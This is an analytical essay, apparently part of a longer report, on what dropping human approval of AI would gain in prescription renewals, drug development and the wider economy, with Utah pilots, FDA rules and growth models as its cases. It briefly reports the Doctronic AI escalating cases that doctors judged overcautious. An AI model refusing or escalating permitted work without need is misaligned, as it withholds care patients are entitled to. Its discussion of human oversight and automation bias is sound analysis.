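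The chatbot can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a treatment, change a dose, or handle controlled substances or injections. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company in return for safety and privacy commitments.

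Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every AI prescription renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Early headlines had described renewals without a doctor. In the second phase, doctors would check only 10% of cases.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 66 of the 72 and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other six or so. A second doctor usually thought the extra information unnecessary, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. Doctors considered about nine of the 28 escalations overcautious.

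If the AI had handled its 72 cases alone, the same doctors could have covered 3.6 times as many requests. It is harder to say how many patients that would have harmed, because the sample was small and asking for a lab result doesn't prove that the renewal was dangerous. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they were judging a recommendation instead of deciding for themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. A better test would hide the AI's answer until the doctor had decided.

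Utah has begun an independent review. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside team that tried to trick the system found some weaknesses.

Having doctors review every case may also protect patients less over time. Like Gwern, Mitchell and colleagues expect people who oversee machines to lose the skills they need to catch mistakes. They suggest rotating reviewers and building pauses into the software. Their position paper draws on many fields besides medicine, but a doctor who agrees with nine out of ten renewals is in the situation they describe.

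Checking only a sample would be less tedious for the doctors, but it would catch far fewer errors. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous and the AI issues 10,000. A 10% sample would contain one of the ten dangerous renewals on average, with a 35% chance of containing none. The checks would show roughly how often the AI and the doctors disagree, but most of the patients at risk would get their pills without a doctor checking the renewal.

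### First prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah let a second company, Nolla Health, prescribe for patients who had no earlier prescription. The app grades a patient's acne from photographs, asks about their health and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

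To move to the next phase, the AI has to match the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a reason why the patient mustn't have the drug (Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026)). Doctronic's 91% agreement with its first reviewers would not have met the first condition. For the second, 100 patients provide only weak evidence. Even if the AI missed no hard stops among them, the true rate of misses could be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where the likely side effects are redness and peeling, but not for a blood thinner.

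### Approved devices and European law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed a narrower kind of autonomous diagnosis since 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without an eye doctor. In a trial with about 900 patients at primary-care clinics, the software detected about 87% of those with the disease and cleared about 90% of those without it.

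If 100 out of 1,000 diabetic patients have the disease, the software refers 87 of them to a specialist, along with 90 patients who don't have it, and misses 13. The specialist sees 177 patients instead of 1,000. The task suits a machine because it involves one question and one standard photograph, and because a false alarm leads only to an appointment. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency has not authorised any general medical chatbot. The agency plans to take a hands-off approach to such software.

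In the European Union, the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The people responsible must be able to spot anomalies, avoid over-relying on the system, and override or stop it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules like these rarely address whether anyone can do this at each decision. The Act does not require a person to approve every output, so having someone on the loop may satisfy it. The duty is not yet in force. An amendment in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, which includes most medical devices.

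### What a provider without doctors would gain

Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Most of the saving comes from using the AI rather than from removing the doctor. If a dermatologist who costs $300 an hour spent two minutes approving the app's choice, that would add $10.

Letting AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval also saves only a modest amount. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and an ordinary renewal takes three minutes, the doctor's time costs $7.50. A provider that lets AI handle 72% of requests alone pays for a doctor only in the other 28%, which averages $2.10 a request. A rival might keep the doctor but use AI to gather the information in one place, so that each of the easy cases takes the doctor one minute, for an average of $3.90 a request. Skipping the approval therefore saves $1.80, which matters for a $4 service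 but would do little to reduce the overall cost of medicine.

Requiring a doctor's approval makes even less difference to waiting time. New patients in large American cities wait an average of about 26 days for a first appointment (cited in Medical Economics, 2026). AI alone could renew a prescription in minutes, but an on-call doctor who approved the renewal within an hour would still eliminate more than 99% of that wait.

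If a doctor must review every case, the number of patients served depends on how many doctors are available. About 22% of Utah's adults have no primary-care provider, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). That is roughly 550,000 people. If each needed four prescription renewals a year and a doctor spent three minutes on each renewal, the work would occupy about 60 full-time doctors. If AI prepared the cases and a doctor spent one minute on each, it would take 20. A state can find 20 doctors, but a poor country with few doctors might not be able to.

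Automating diagnosis would free up much more of physicians' time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the 2024 trial, physicians with GPT-4 still took almost nine minutes per case, only 8% less time than those without it. If AI alone really is as accurate as a physician using AI, those nine minutes add no accuracy. A defector's advantage could be large in diagnosis, but regulators have allowed the least automation there.

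### Hands, records and payment

Software can't feel a lump, take blood or set a bone. If doctors spend half their working time on examinations and procedures, software that took over everything else would let the same doctors see at most twice as many patients. Nurses could do some of the physical work, but the provider would have to hire them.

Missing records limit the AI even when the patient doesn't need a physical exam. The database Doctronic relies on shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed. It doesn't reliably show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant, or that a specialist stopped the drug last month. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to full medical records but decided against it. It recommended that Doctronic ask for the records or offer a free video appointment, and note the reason if the patient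 refuses both.

The office mainly argues that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Doctors approve them in batches, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill from their own records. That is a fair point, but the office concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also concedes that up-to-date records matter most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. It answers that the drugs most dependent on recent tests are already off the list.

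Delay also harms patients. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder, who has a product to sell, attributes roughly 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription.

American payment rules are a poor fit for a provider with no doctors. Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older people, pays largely for the time clinicians spend on each visit, plus their expenses. Holland & Knight explain that autonomous AI costs a lot to build and almost nothing per use, so paying for it by the visit could encourage unnecessary visits. In July 2026 Medicare's administrators proposed a separate category for software, with 21 codes that include AI for diabetic eye disease. A provider can avoid the problem by charging patients directly, as Doctronic does, but it then loses those who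 expect insurance to pay.

Patients also have to agree. Some will want to talk to a person, and that preference may be stronger after something goes wrong. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor. But its terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees. The Utah office asked it to remove the malpractice clause and not to apply the cap to renewals.

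### Patients' safety and doctors' income

Several states have drafted laws licensing medical AI using a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank. The institute's Adam Meier told Perrone that resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. But Alan Smith, who heads Utah's medical licensing board, points out that Doctronic may renew blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

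Both sides have money at stake. Doctors could lose income, and the Cicero Institute's founder also co-founded the AI software company Palantir. Motives therefore don't settle much, and it is more useful to ask whether each rule could be met by an AI that does the job as safely as a doctor. Such an AI could meet Nolla's 95% agreement requirement, or a requirement for a recent kidney test before renewing a blood thinner, but no amount of evidence would let it meet a rule that only a licensed human may prescribe.

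A rule that fails the test can still be useful. A licence is also a rough guarantee of competence, and it gives the patient somebody to complain about. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants AI to earn something similar by passing standardised tests, which would keep the guarantee without requiring a human. By contrast, each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even when no clinician wrote it. If that clinician has no real chance to check the prescription, the only protection the name gives the patient is someone to blame.

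The licensing board's objections improved the Utah pilot. In March, 11 board members asked the state to stop the programme, which they had learned about from the news. The state refused, but after the criticism its AI office proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the programme's drug list and adding questions about bleeding and regular doctor's visits for people on blood thinners. The programme's oversight board has five AI specialists and no doctor, so it might well have missed these risks.

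The need for permission also makes a lasting lead unlikely. A trading firm can remove human approval overnight, but a medical provider has to ask first, and its rivals can ask for the same thing. Utah's AI office can't waive a rule unless the agency that regulates the profession agrees (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*). A Utah waiver doesn't apply in other states or change federal law. Doctronic was the only company offering AI prescription renewals in Utah for about nine months, until the state approved a competing service from August AI in October.

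## Drug development

Any drug goes through years of tests, first in animals and then in people, before a doctor or a chatbot prescribes it. The tests take so long because most diseases change slowly, nobody can reliably predict what a new molecule will do in the body, and the law requires evidence before a company may sell a drug.

### From target to approval

Researchers start with a target, usually a protein that they think drives a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it, then modify the molecule until it is stable, reaches the right tissue and doesn't poison cells. The best version becomes the preclinical candidate, which they test in animals. In phase I, a few dozen people, usually healthy, take the drug so that doctors can check its safety and dose. Phase II tests whether the drug helps patients, and often involves a few hundred of them. Phase III compares it with a placebo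 or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 3–5 years | – |
| Animal tests | 1–2 years | – |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Review | 1.3 years | 92% |

The last four durations are averages for 2011–2020 and add up to the 10.5 years that the industry association BIO (2021) reports for the path from phase I to approval. The success rates, from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, cover 2014 to 2023. Of 100 drugs that enter phase I, 47 reach phase II, 13 reach phase III, and fewer than seven reach the market, so a company has to start trials of about 15 drugs to get one approved.

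Drug development is not getting faster. The average programme took 10 years from phase I to approval in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Finding and enrolling patients alone took 16.3 months. Smith, Hart and colleagues' *Accelerating Drug Development* reports a median development time of about eight years for drugs approved between 2020 and 2024, but the fastest quarter of cancer drugs took less than 5.7 years and the slowest quarter more than 11.8.

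### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of what AI can do for a single drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. One of Insilico's programs identified TNIK, a protein nobody had linked to the disease before, and another generated molecules to block it.

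Insilico took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a preclinical candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the usual time at three to five years. The 18-month figure is Insilico's own, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a similar pace across 22 of the company's candidates, at 12 to 18 months per candidate.

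After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2, with 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how doctors randomly assigned the patients to four equal groups. For 12 weeks, the groups took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo, on top of their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

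This is a promising result, but each group had only about 18 people. The trial's 95% confidence intervals, published in 2025, overlap. They are 11 to 186 mL for the 60 mg group and −116 to 76 mL for the placebo group. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in the phase III trial of rentosertib. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase III if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030. Phase I began in early 2022, so rentosertib would spend about eight years in human trials and review, the same as the median drug. AI saved perhaps two or three years before human trials began, but has so far saved no time since.

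Insilico treated its first phase 3 patient 22 months after announcing the first phase 2a results in November 2024, an ordinary gap between trials.

### Success rates of AI-discovered drugs

AI may also produce drugs that fail less often. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of drugs from AI-focused companies up to the end of 2023. In phase I, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded (about 87%), and in phase II, 4 of 10 did.

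The latest figures show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a phase I success rate of 75% over the most recent three years for small companies' drugs with verified AI involvement, substantially higher than for comparable companies' other drugs. In phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI drugs had finished phase III to compare. Roland cautions that the sample is small, but doesn't give its size.

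Ten phase II results are very weak evidence on whether AI-discovered drugs succeed more often than the industry's 28%. If their true success rate were also 28%, four or more out of ten would still succeed about 30% of the time.

The advantage might plausibly fade after phase I. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that phase I mostly tests the molecule, which AI is good at designing, while phase II tests whether hitting the target helps patients. Even a perfectly designed molecule fails if the theory of the disease is wrong. A less flattering explanation from Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, is that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are rarer to begin with.

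Some AI-assisted drugs have had disappointing results in patients. Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug failed (*AI in Drug Discovery*). As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a review by the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

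Raising the phase I success rate from 47% to 75%, with later stages unchanged, would increase a drug's overall chance of approval from 6.7% to 10.6%. The same number of candidates would then produce 1.6 times as many approved drugs, which is worth a lot of money. But a company gets this gain by using AI, whether or not its scientists approve each step.

### Time spent waiting for decisions

AI can speed up drug development while humans stay in the loop. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, five of them before human trials. If AI cuts those five years to one, development takes eight years and is 1.5 times as fast, whether or not the developer keeps humans in the loop. Removing human approval saves only the time spent waiting for someone to decide.

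The gaps between trials give some idea of how long that is. They added 17 months to a typical programme in 2024 (Roland, 2025, in *Global Trends in R&D 2025*). In 2025 they grew by three months (IQVIA Institute, *Global R&D Trends 2026*, 2026) to about 20 months, or a sixth of a ten-year programme.

Delays in making decisions account for only part of each gap. Executives interviewed by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development also blamed long exchanges with regulators, missing information, late preparation for work such as manufacturing, and slow agreement within the company. One company estimated it spent four to five months going back and forth over the phase III plan, some of it after meeting the regulator (Applied Clinical Trials' *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (2021)).

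If human decisions take five months in each of the two gaps between phases, removing them would shorten the eight-year programme from 96 months to 86, making it 1.12 times as fast. If they take five months in total, the programme would be 1.05 times as fast. These numbers are based on one company's guess, so they could easily be off by a factor of two.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, gave a much larger figure in April 2026. He said 45% of the time between the start of phase I and the application for approval is "dead time", in which staff do paperwork instead of running a trial (Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data*). Eliminating all of it would make that stretch 1.8 times as fast. But AI can also do the paperwork at a company whose staff sign it at the end, so a company wouldn't have to defect to get most of that saving.

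Drug developers can also close the gap between phase II and phase III trials without taking humans out of the loop. Among drugs approved between 2008 and 2018 without an expedited review, 18% had no gap because the trials overlapped. The rest had an average gap of 17 months.

### Laboratories run by AI

A defector has more to gain in the laboratory, where it can run one experiment after another without asking a regulator. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells over six rounds, and the best one cut production costs by 40% from the previous record. People still prepared chemicals and loaded the machines, and the result covers a single protein that is easy to measure.

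FutureHouse, a non-profit research group, reported in May 2025 that its system Robin had proposed an existing glaucoma drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested the experiments and analysed the data, while people did the laboratory work. The project took about ten weeks, but the evidence came from cells in a dish.

Cell growth limits how fast even a fully automated laboratory can work, because many human cells divide only about once a day. If an experiment needs ten days for cells to grow, two days for robots to handle them and one day for a person to approve the next round, removing the person shortens the cycle from 13 days to 12. Similarly, if AI has already cut the work before human trials to one year of an eight-year programme, eliminating that year would still leave seven.

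A small lead in the laboratory could still matter if it let a company patent a molecule first, but a patent on one molecule rarely stops competitors from developing other drugs against the same target. Amgen's sotorasib was the first approved drug against a cancer protein called KRAS, and a competitor's drug for the same mutation followed about a year and a half later.

### Many candidates at once

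Testing drugs in parallel shortens the wait for a drug that works, though each trial still takes as long. If each drug entering phase I has a 6.7% chance of approval, ten independent candidates for the same disease have a 50% chance of producing at least one approved drug. The chance is lower if all ten act on the same target, because they may all fail for the same reason.

Platform trials cut costs by testing several drugs under one plan with a shared placebo group. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses data from a platform trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. It assumes that a combined phase II and III trial takes 37 months and about 160 patients per drug, compared with 6.7 years for the two phases in sequence. The combined design saves more than three and a half years, several times what removing human decisions would save. It does not guarantee a treatment, though,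 and the first four drugs in the ALS trial all missed their main goal.

AI could supply drug candidates much faster than doctors could find patients to test them. A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's phase III would need 32,000 people with a fairly rare lung disease who are willing to join a trial and can reach a hospital that runs one.

### Simulation and surrogate measures

Software can't yet predict trial outcomes reliably enough for companies to skip the trials. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes HINT, a model that predicts results from the molecule, the disease and the trial's eligibility rules. Its F1 score for phase II is 0.62, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of predicted successes that are real with the share of real successes that the model identifies. If those two shares were equal, 38% of its predicted successes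 would be failures. Predictions this accurate help a company choose which drugs to test, but patients would want more certainty before relying on them.

A surrogate measure stands in for the outcome that patients care about, as tumour shrinkage does for survival. Using one can save a lot of time, as the cancer drug sotorasib shows. Amgen continued the drug's phase I trial directly into phase II, and the FDA approved it because tumours shrank in about 36% of patients. People made all the decisions, and Smith and colleagues put the time from phase I to approval at 2.8 years, including 0.4 years for the FDA's review, compared with a median of about eight years for cancer drugs.

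But a surrogate can mislead. Sotorasib's follow-up trial did not show that patients lived longer on it than on chemotherapy. In December 2023 the FDA declined to convert the drug's provisional approval to a full one and asked for another trial.

For slow diseases, a short trial also needs far more patients. Suppose people with lung fibrosis lose 200 mL of lung capacity a year, and a drug halves the loss. After 52 weeks the treated group is 100 mL ahead, but after 12 weeks only 23 mL. Measurements vary as much between patients in both trials, and the number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the shorter trial needs about 19 times as many. If the 52-week trial needed 320 patients, the 12-week trial would need about 6,000, and recruiting them would probably take longer than the 40 weeks saved. A more precise measurement would help, and AI might invent one,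 but somebody would first have to follow patients for years to show that it predicts how they do.

### Looser rules

American regulators are already trying to reduce delays. Since February 2026 the FDA has generally asked for one well-controlled trial plus supporting evidence instead of two trials, and vouchers could cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months (BioSpace's *Amgen, AstraZeneca join FDA effort harnessing cloud for real-time clinical trials* (2026)). Dropping the second trial reduces expense and the number of patients needed more than it saves time, since companies often run both trials at once.

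In June the FDA clarified how little manufacturing data it needs before a first human trial, which it says can save companies 6 to 12 months (FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026)). It is also testing a system that lets its reviewers see trial data as they come in, which it hopes could nearly eliminate the pause between phases. Another pilot, announced in September, pairs drugmakers with research institutions to start human trials sooner (Wu's *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026)).

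If a drug got both a two-month review and the full year's saving on manufacturing data, the eight-year programme would take just under six years, making it about 1.4 times as fast. Every company that qualified would benefit, with or without human approval. But in a three-year programme like sotorasib's, cutting five months spent on decisions would make development 1.16 times as fast.

### Amodei's forecast

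In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He argues that most progress comes from a small number of broadly useful tools, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Researchers could have made some of them much earlier. They had known about CRISPR, a bacterial system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

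Amodei also thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their benefit takes many patients and a lot of time. The Covid-19 vaccines worked very well, and regulators authorised the first ones within a year.

The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, even though biologists' tools improved enormously over the same period. Stricter rules and competition from good older drugs explain some of the decline, so the decline doesn't prove that better tools are useless. But it is a reason to doubt that a tenfold gain in discovery would produce a tenfold gain in medicine.

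Timing is also a problem, because a 12-year programme run ten times as fast would take about 14 months, and rentosertib's phase III trial alone treats each patient for 12 months. Amodei could still be right about total output, because many drugs can go through trials at the same time. Patients might see few new medicines for several years and then get decades' worth at once. For that to happen within ten years, most of the discoveries would have to come early, and the trials would have to be more like sotorasib's than rentosertib's.

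Others find the forecast too cautious. They point out that AI need not stop at slightly above human level, and that robots could run many more experiments than people can. By putting more intellectual work into a problem than humanity ever has, AI might find ways around limits that look fixed today. This is hard to rule out, but it is still speculative. For treatments that act quickly and strongly, the forecast seems plausible to me only at its slower end. For slowing ageing or preventing dementia, where the benefit takes years to appear, ten years looks very short.

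### Ignoring regulators

A company that ignored regulators could skip the 16-month review, the negotiations before each trial, the required animal tests and ethics committee approval for experiments on people. Cutting the review and all 20 months between trials would shorten the eight-year programme to five years, making it 1.6 times as fast. A company run by people could do the same, so this speedup doesn't depend on taking humans out of the loop.

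A defector would still have to wait for the disease to progress, because it cannot learn in a month whether a drug slows a year's worth of scarring. It would also have to make the drug, and scaling up production can take months or years. It would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. It would have trouble finding doctors and hospitals willing to enrol those patients.

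A defector could skip the later trials and sell whatever passed phase I. At the industry's success rates, only about 14 of every 100 such drugs would have won approval. Some of the other 86 might be good drugs that companies dropped for commercial reasons, but most would be useless or harmful, and the defector wouldn't know which were which. Insurers and hospitals in most rich countries wouldn't buy any of these drugs.

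## Whether gains in separate domains add up to a general lead

A company that dropped human approval would win nearly every race in high-speed trading but gain very little in drug trials. Whether a few wins like the first would add up to a general lead depends on how much one part of an economy can help the rest. In one recent economic model, autonomous AI makes an economy several times larger within 20 years, but in another, even unlimited software makes the United States only about 2% richer.

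### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the think tank RAND, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, it can do any job at least as well as a person and can copy itself. Output in Tool World is

K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

where K is the stock of machines and buildings, A the level of technology, H the number of human workers and α a constant, 0.35. In Agent World, agents join the workforce, so output is

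K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)

Here N is the number of agents and ω is the number of workers one agent can replace, which Sytsma sets between 1 and 10. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy buys, with spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP and hardware prices falling 15% a year. Starting between 2026 and 2030, the falling price also lets the economy run more agents on each unit of hardware.

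AI also speeds up research, which raises A. In Tool World, it makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, each agent does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers.

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with random values from these ranges. On average, Tool World grew by 2.0% a year, barely faster than an economy without AI (1.8%). Agent World grew by 5.8% a year, and its GDP in 2045 was on average 3.55 times Tool World's.

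Agent World's lead is smaller in a typical run than on average. An economy that grows by 5.8% a year instead of 2.0% is about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and the median gap of 2.6 points makes it only about 1.7 times as large. The average ratio is higher because growth explodes in some runs. A single run in which Agent World ended up 1,000 times as large would add 1 to the average.

Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In those runs, agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce. The result may also be partly due to the research equation, which gives human researchers a boost from AI tools in Tool World but not in Agent World. A real economy with agents would presumably keep the tools.

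### The jump at 90%

Sytsma finds that agents add little to growth until they have almost replaced human researchers. When agents made up less than a quarter of all researchers, Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World. When they made up 90% or more, the gap in annual growth by 2045 was much larger, though Sytsma's report gives it in different places as more than 15, at least 25 and more than 30 percentage points. Sytsma attributes this pattern to new ideas getting harder to find as knowledge accumulates, which only a huge number of agents can offset. In the 90% runs, productivity growth slumps until about 2040 and then recovers.

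If this is right, a country that keeps people in most research jobs would miss nearly all of the benefit. But the jump comes partly from how the share is calculated. With 100 human researchers, agents make up 10% of all researchers when there are 11 agents, 50% when there are 100, and 90% when there are 900. Going from 10% to 50% therefore adds 89 agents, while going from 50% to 90% adds 800.

The share is also a result of each run, and Sytsma did not vary it separately. A run reaches 90% because its random values make agents cheap and plentiful, which would raise output in factories and offices anyway.

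### How human numbers limit Tool World

Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as an economy limited by the growth of its human population. The model also assumes weak tools, which help researchers but do nothing directly for workers who make goods or provide services. If AI made those workers 30% more productive, Tool World's output would immediately rise by about 19%, by the formula above, whereas the tools in the model add only 3% by 2045.

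Neither Tool World nor Agent World includes people who supervise agents, as a rival that keeps humans in the loop would. In the earlier cyber example, one reviewer could handle 25 agents. If everyone in Tool World supervised 25 agents, and each agent did one person's work, output would be about eight times as high, with people still approving everything. Tool World would need enough hardware to run all those agents, but Agent World needs hardware for its agents too. At that rate of checking, the number of people would limit output only once there were more than 25 agents per person.

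The model doesn't include energy either. Sytsma cites a forecast that the world's AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times as much as in 2022. Many runs have millions or billions of agents by 2045. If each needed a kilowatt, a billion would use 1,000 gigawatts, about three times that forecast. The wide range for how many agents a unit of hardware can run may account for some of this, but the model includes no check on whether anyone could build the power stations.

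The model also leaves out alignment failures, in which AI pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Every agent in it is safe and useful. Sytsma calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the output it loses by 2045, depending on how strongly a planner dislikes risk. A planner who saw a real danger of catastrophe might well think Tool World's safety is worth that much.

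Each world in the model is a single economy with no rivals, so the model can't show whether slower countries would fall behind for good or catch up by buying and copying what the faster one produced. It is more useful as a rough upper limit on what agents could add to an economy than as an estimate of one actor's lead.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect much slower change. Their model divides all production into tasks. A machine or a person can do each task, whichever is cheaper, but one task is a poor substitute for another. Leaving out some details, total output is

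Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where Y_i is the amount of task i and σ is the elasticity of substitution, the same measure that Demirer and colleagues used for software. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Any σ below 1 makes every task a weak link, so unlimited amounts of all the other tasks can't make up for the one that is missing.

If AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output would be

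(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times as large. Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would make the country 2% richer, which is the figure that Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives. At the model's own value of 0.3, it would be less than 1%. Even if AI did half of all paid human work in unlimited amounts, about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

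Computers are the best evidence for weak links. The number of transistors on a chip has increased by a factor of about 50 million since the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so abundant that each extra unit was worth very little.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti base σ on studies of how easily machines replace workers, and the estimates they cite range from 0.3 to 0.7. If σ were 0.75, unlimited AI for a third of the economy would multiply output by 3.4. They also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If automation actually happened at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people have improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year in machines' favor to 0.1. They describe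 the draft as preliminary.

Human approval is a task, so the same formula gives a rough value for dropping it. If approvals account for 5% of a rival's costs, a defector that no longer needed them would produce about 2% more. But as AI makes the other tasks cheaper, approvals take up a growing share of the remaining costs. If they reached half of all costs, dropping them would raise output by 35%, and at 90% it would multiply output by 2.7. This is Gwern's argument about the human becoming the bottleneck, applied to a whole economy. These estimates hold only if the approvals weren't preventing any mistakes.

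Jones and Tonetti's model also includes feedback, in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from about 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without the acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks always needed people, unlimited automation of the other 95% would make the economy about 3.6 times as large, which happens to be close to RAND's average. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

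### Reaching the last tasks sooner

Critics of the model mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt they will last long. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In practice, however, companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. Jones himself makes the related point that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

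Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third way to do each task, alongside machines and people. If digital workers could do every task, the model would closely resemble RAND's Agent World. So the two models differ mainly in whether agents can do all the work or only part of it, and that question can't be settled with either model.

The personal blog Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at every task that economic growth requires, including physical ones, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Things like energy, rather than labour, would then limit growth. The main evidence is METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, along with some demonstrations of robot dexterity. METR mostly tests work on a computer, so applying its results to physical jobs like rewiring an old building is a guess. Jones cites self-driving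 cars as a warning, since they still haven't replaced most drivers more than 20 years after robot cars finished a desert race in 2005.

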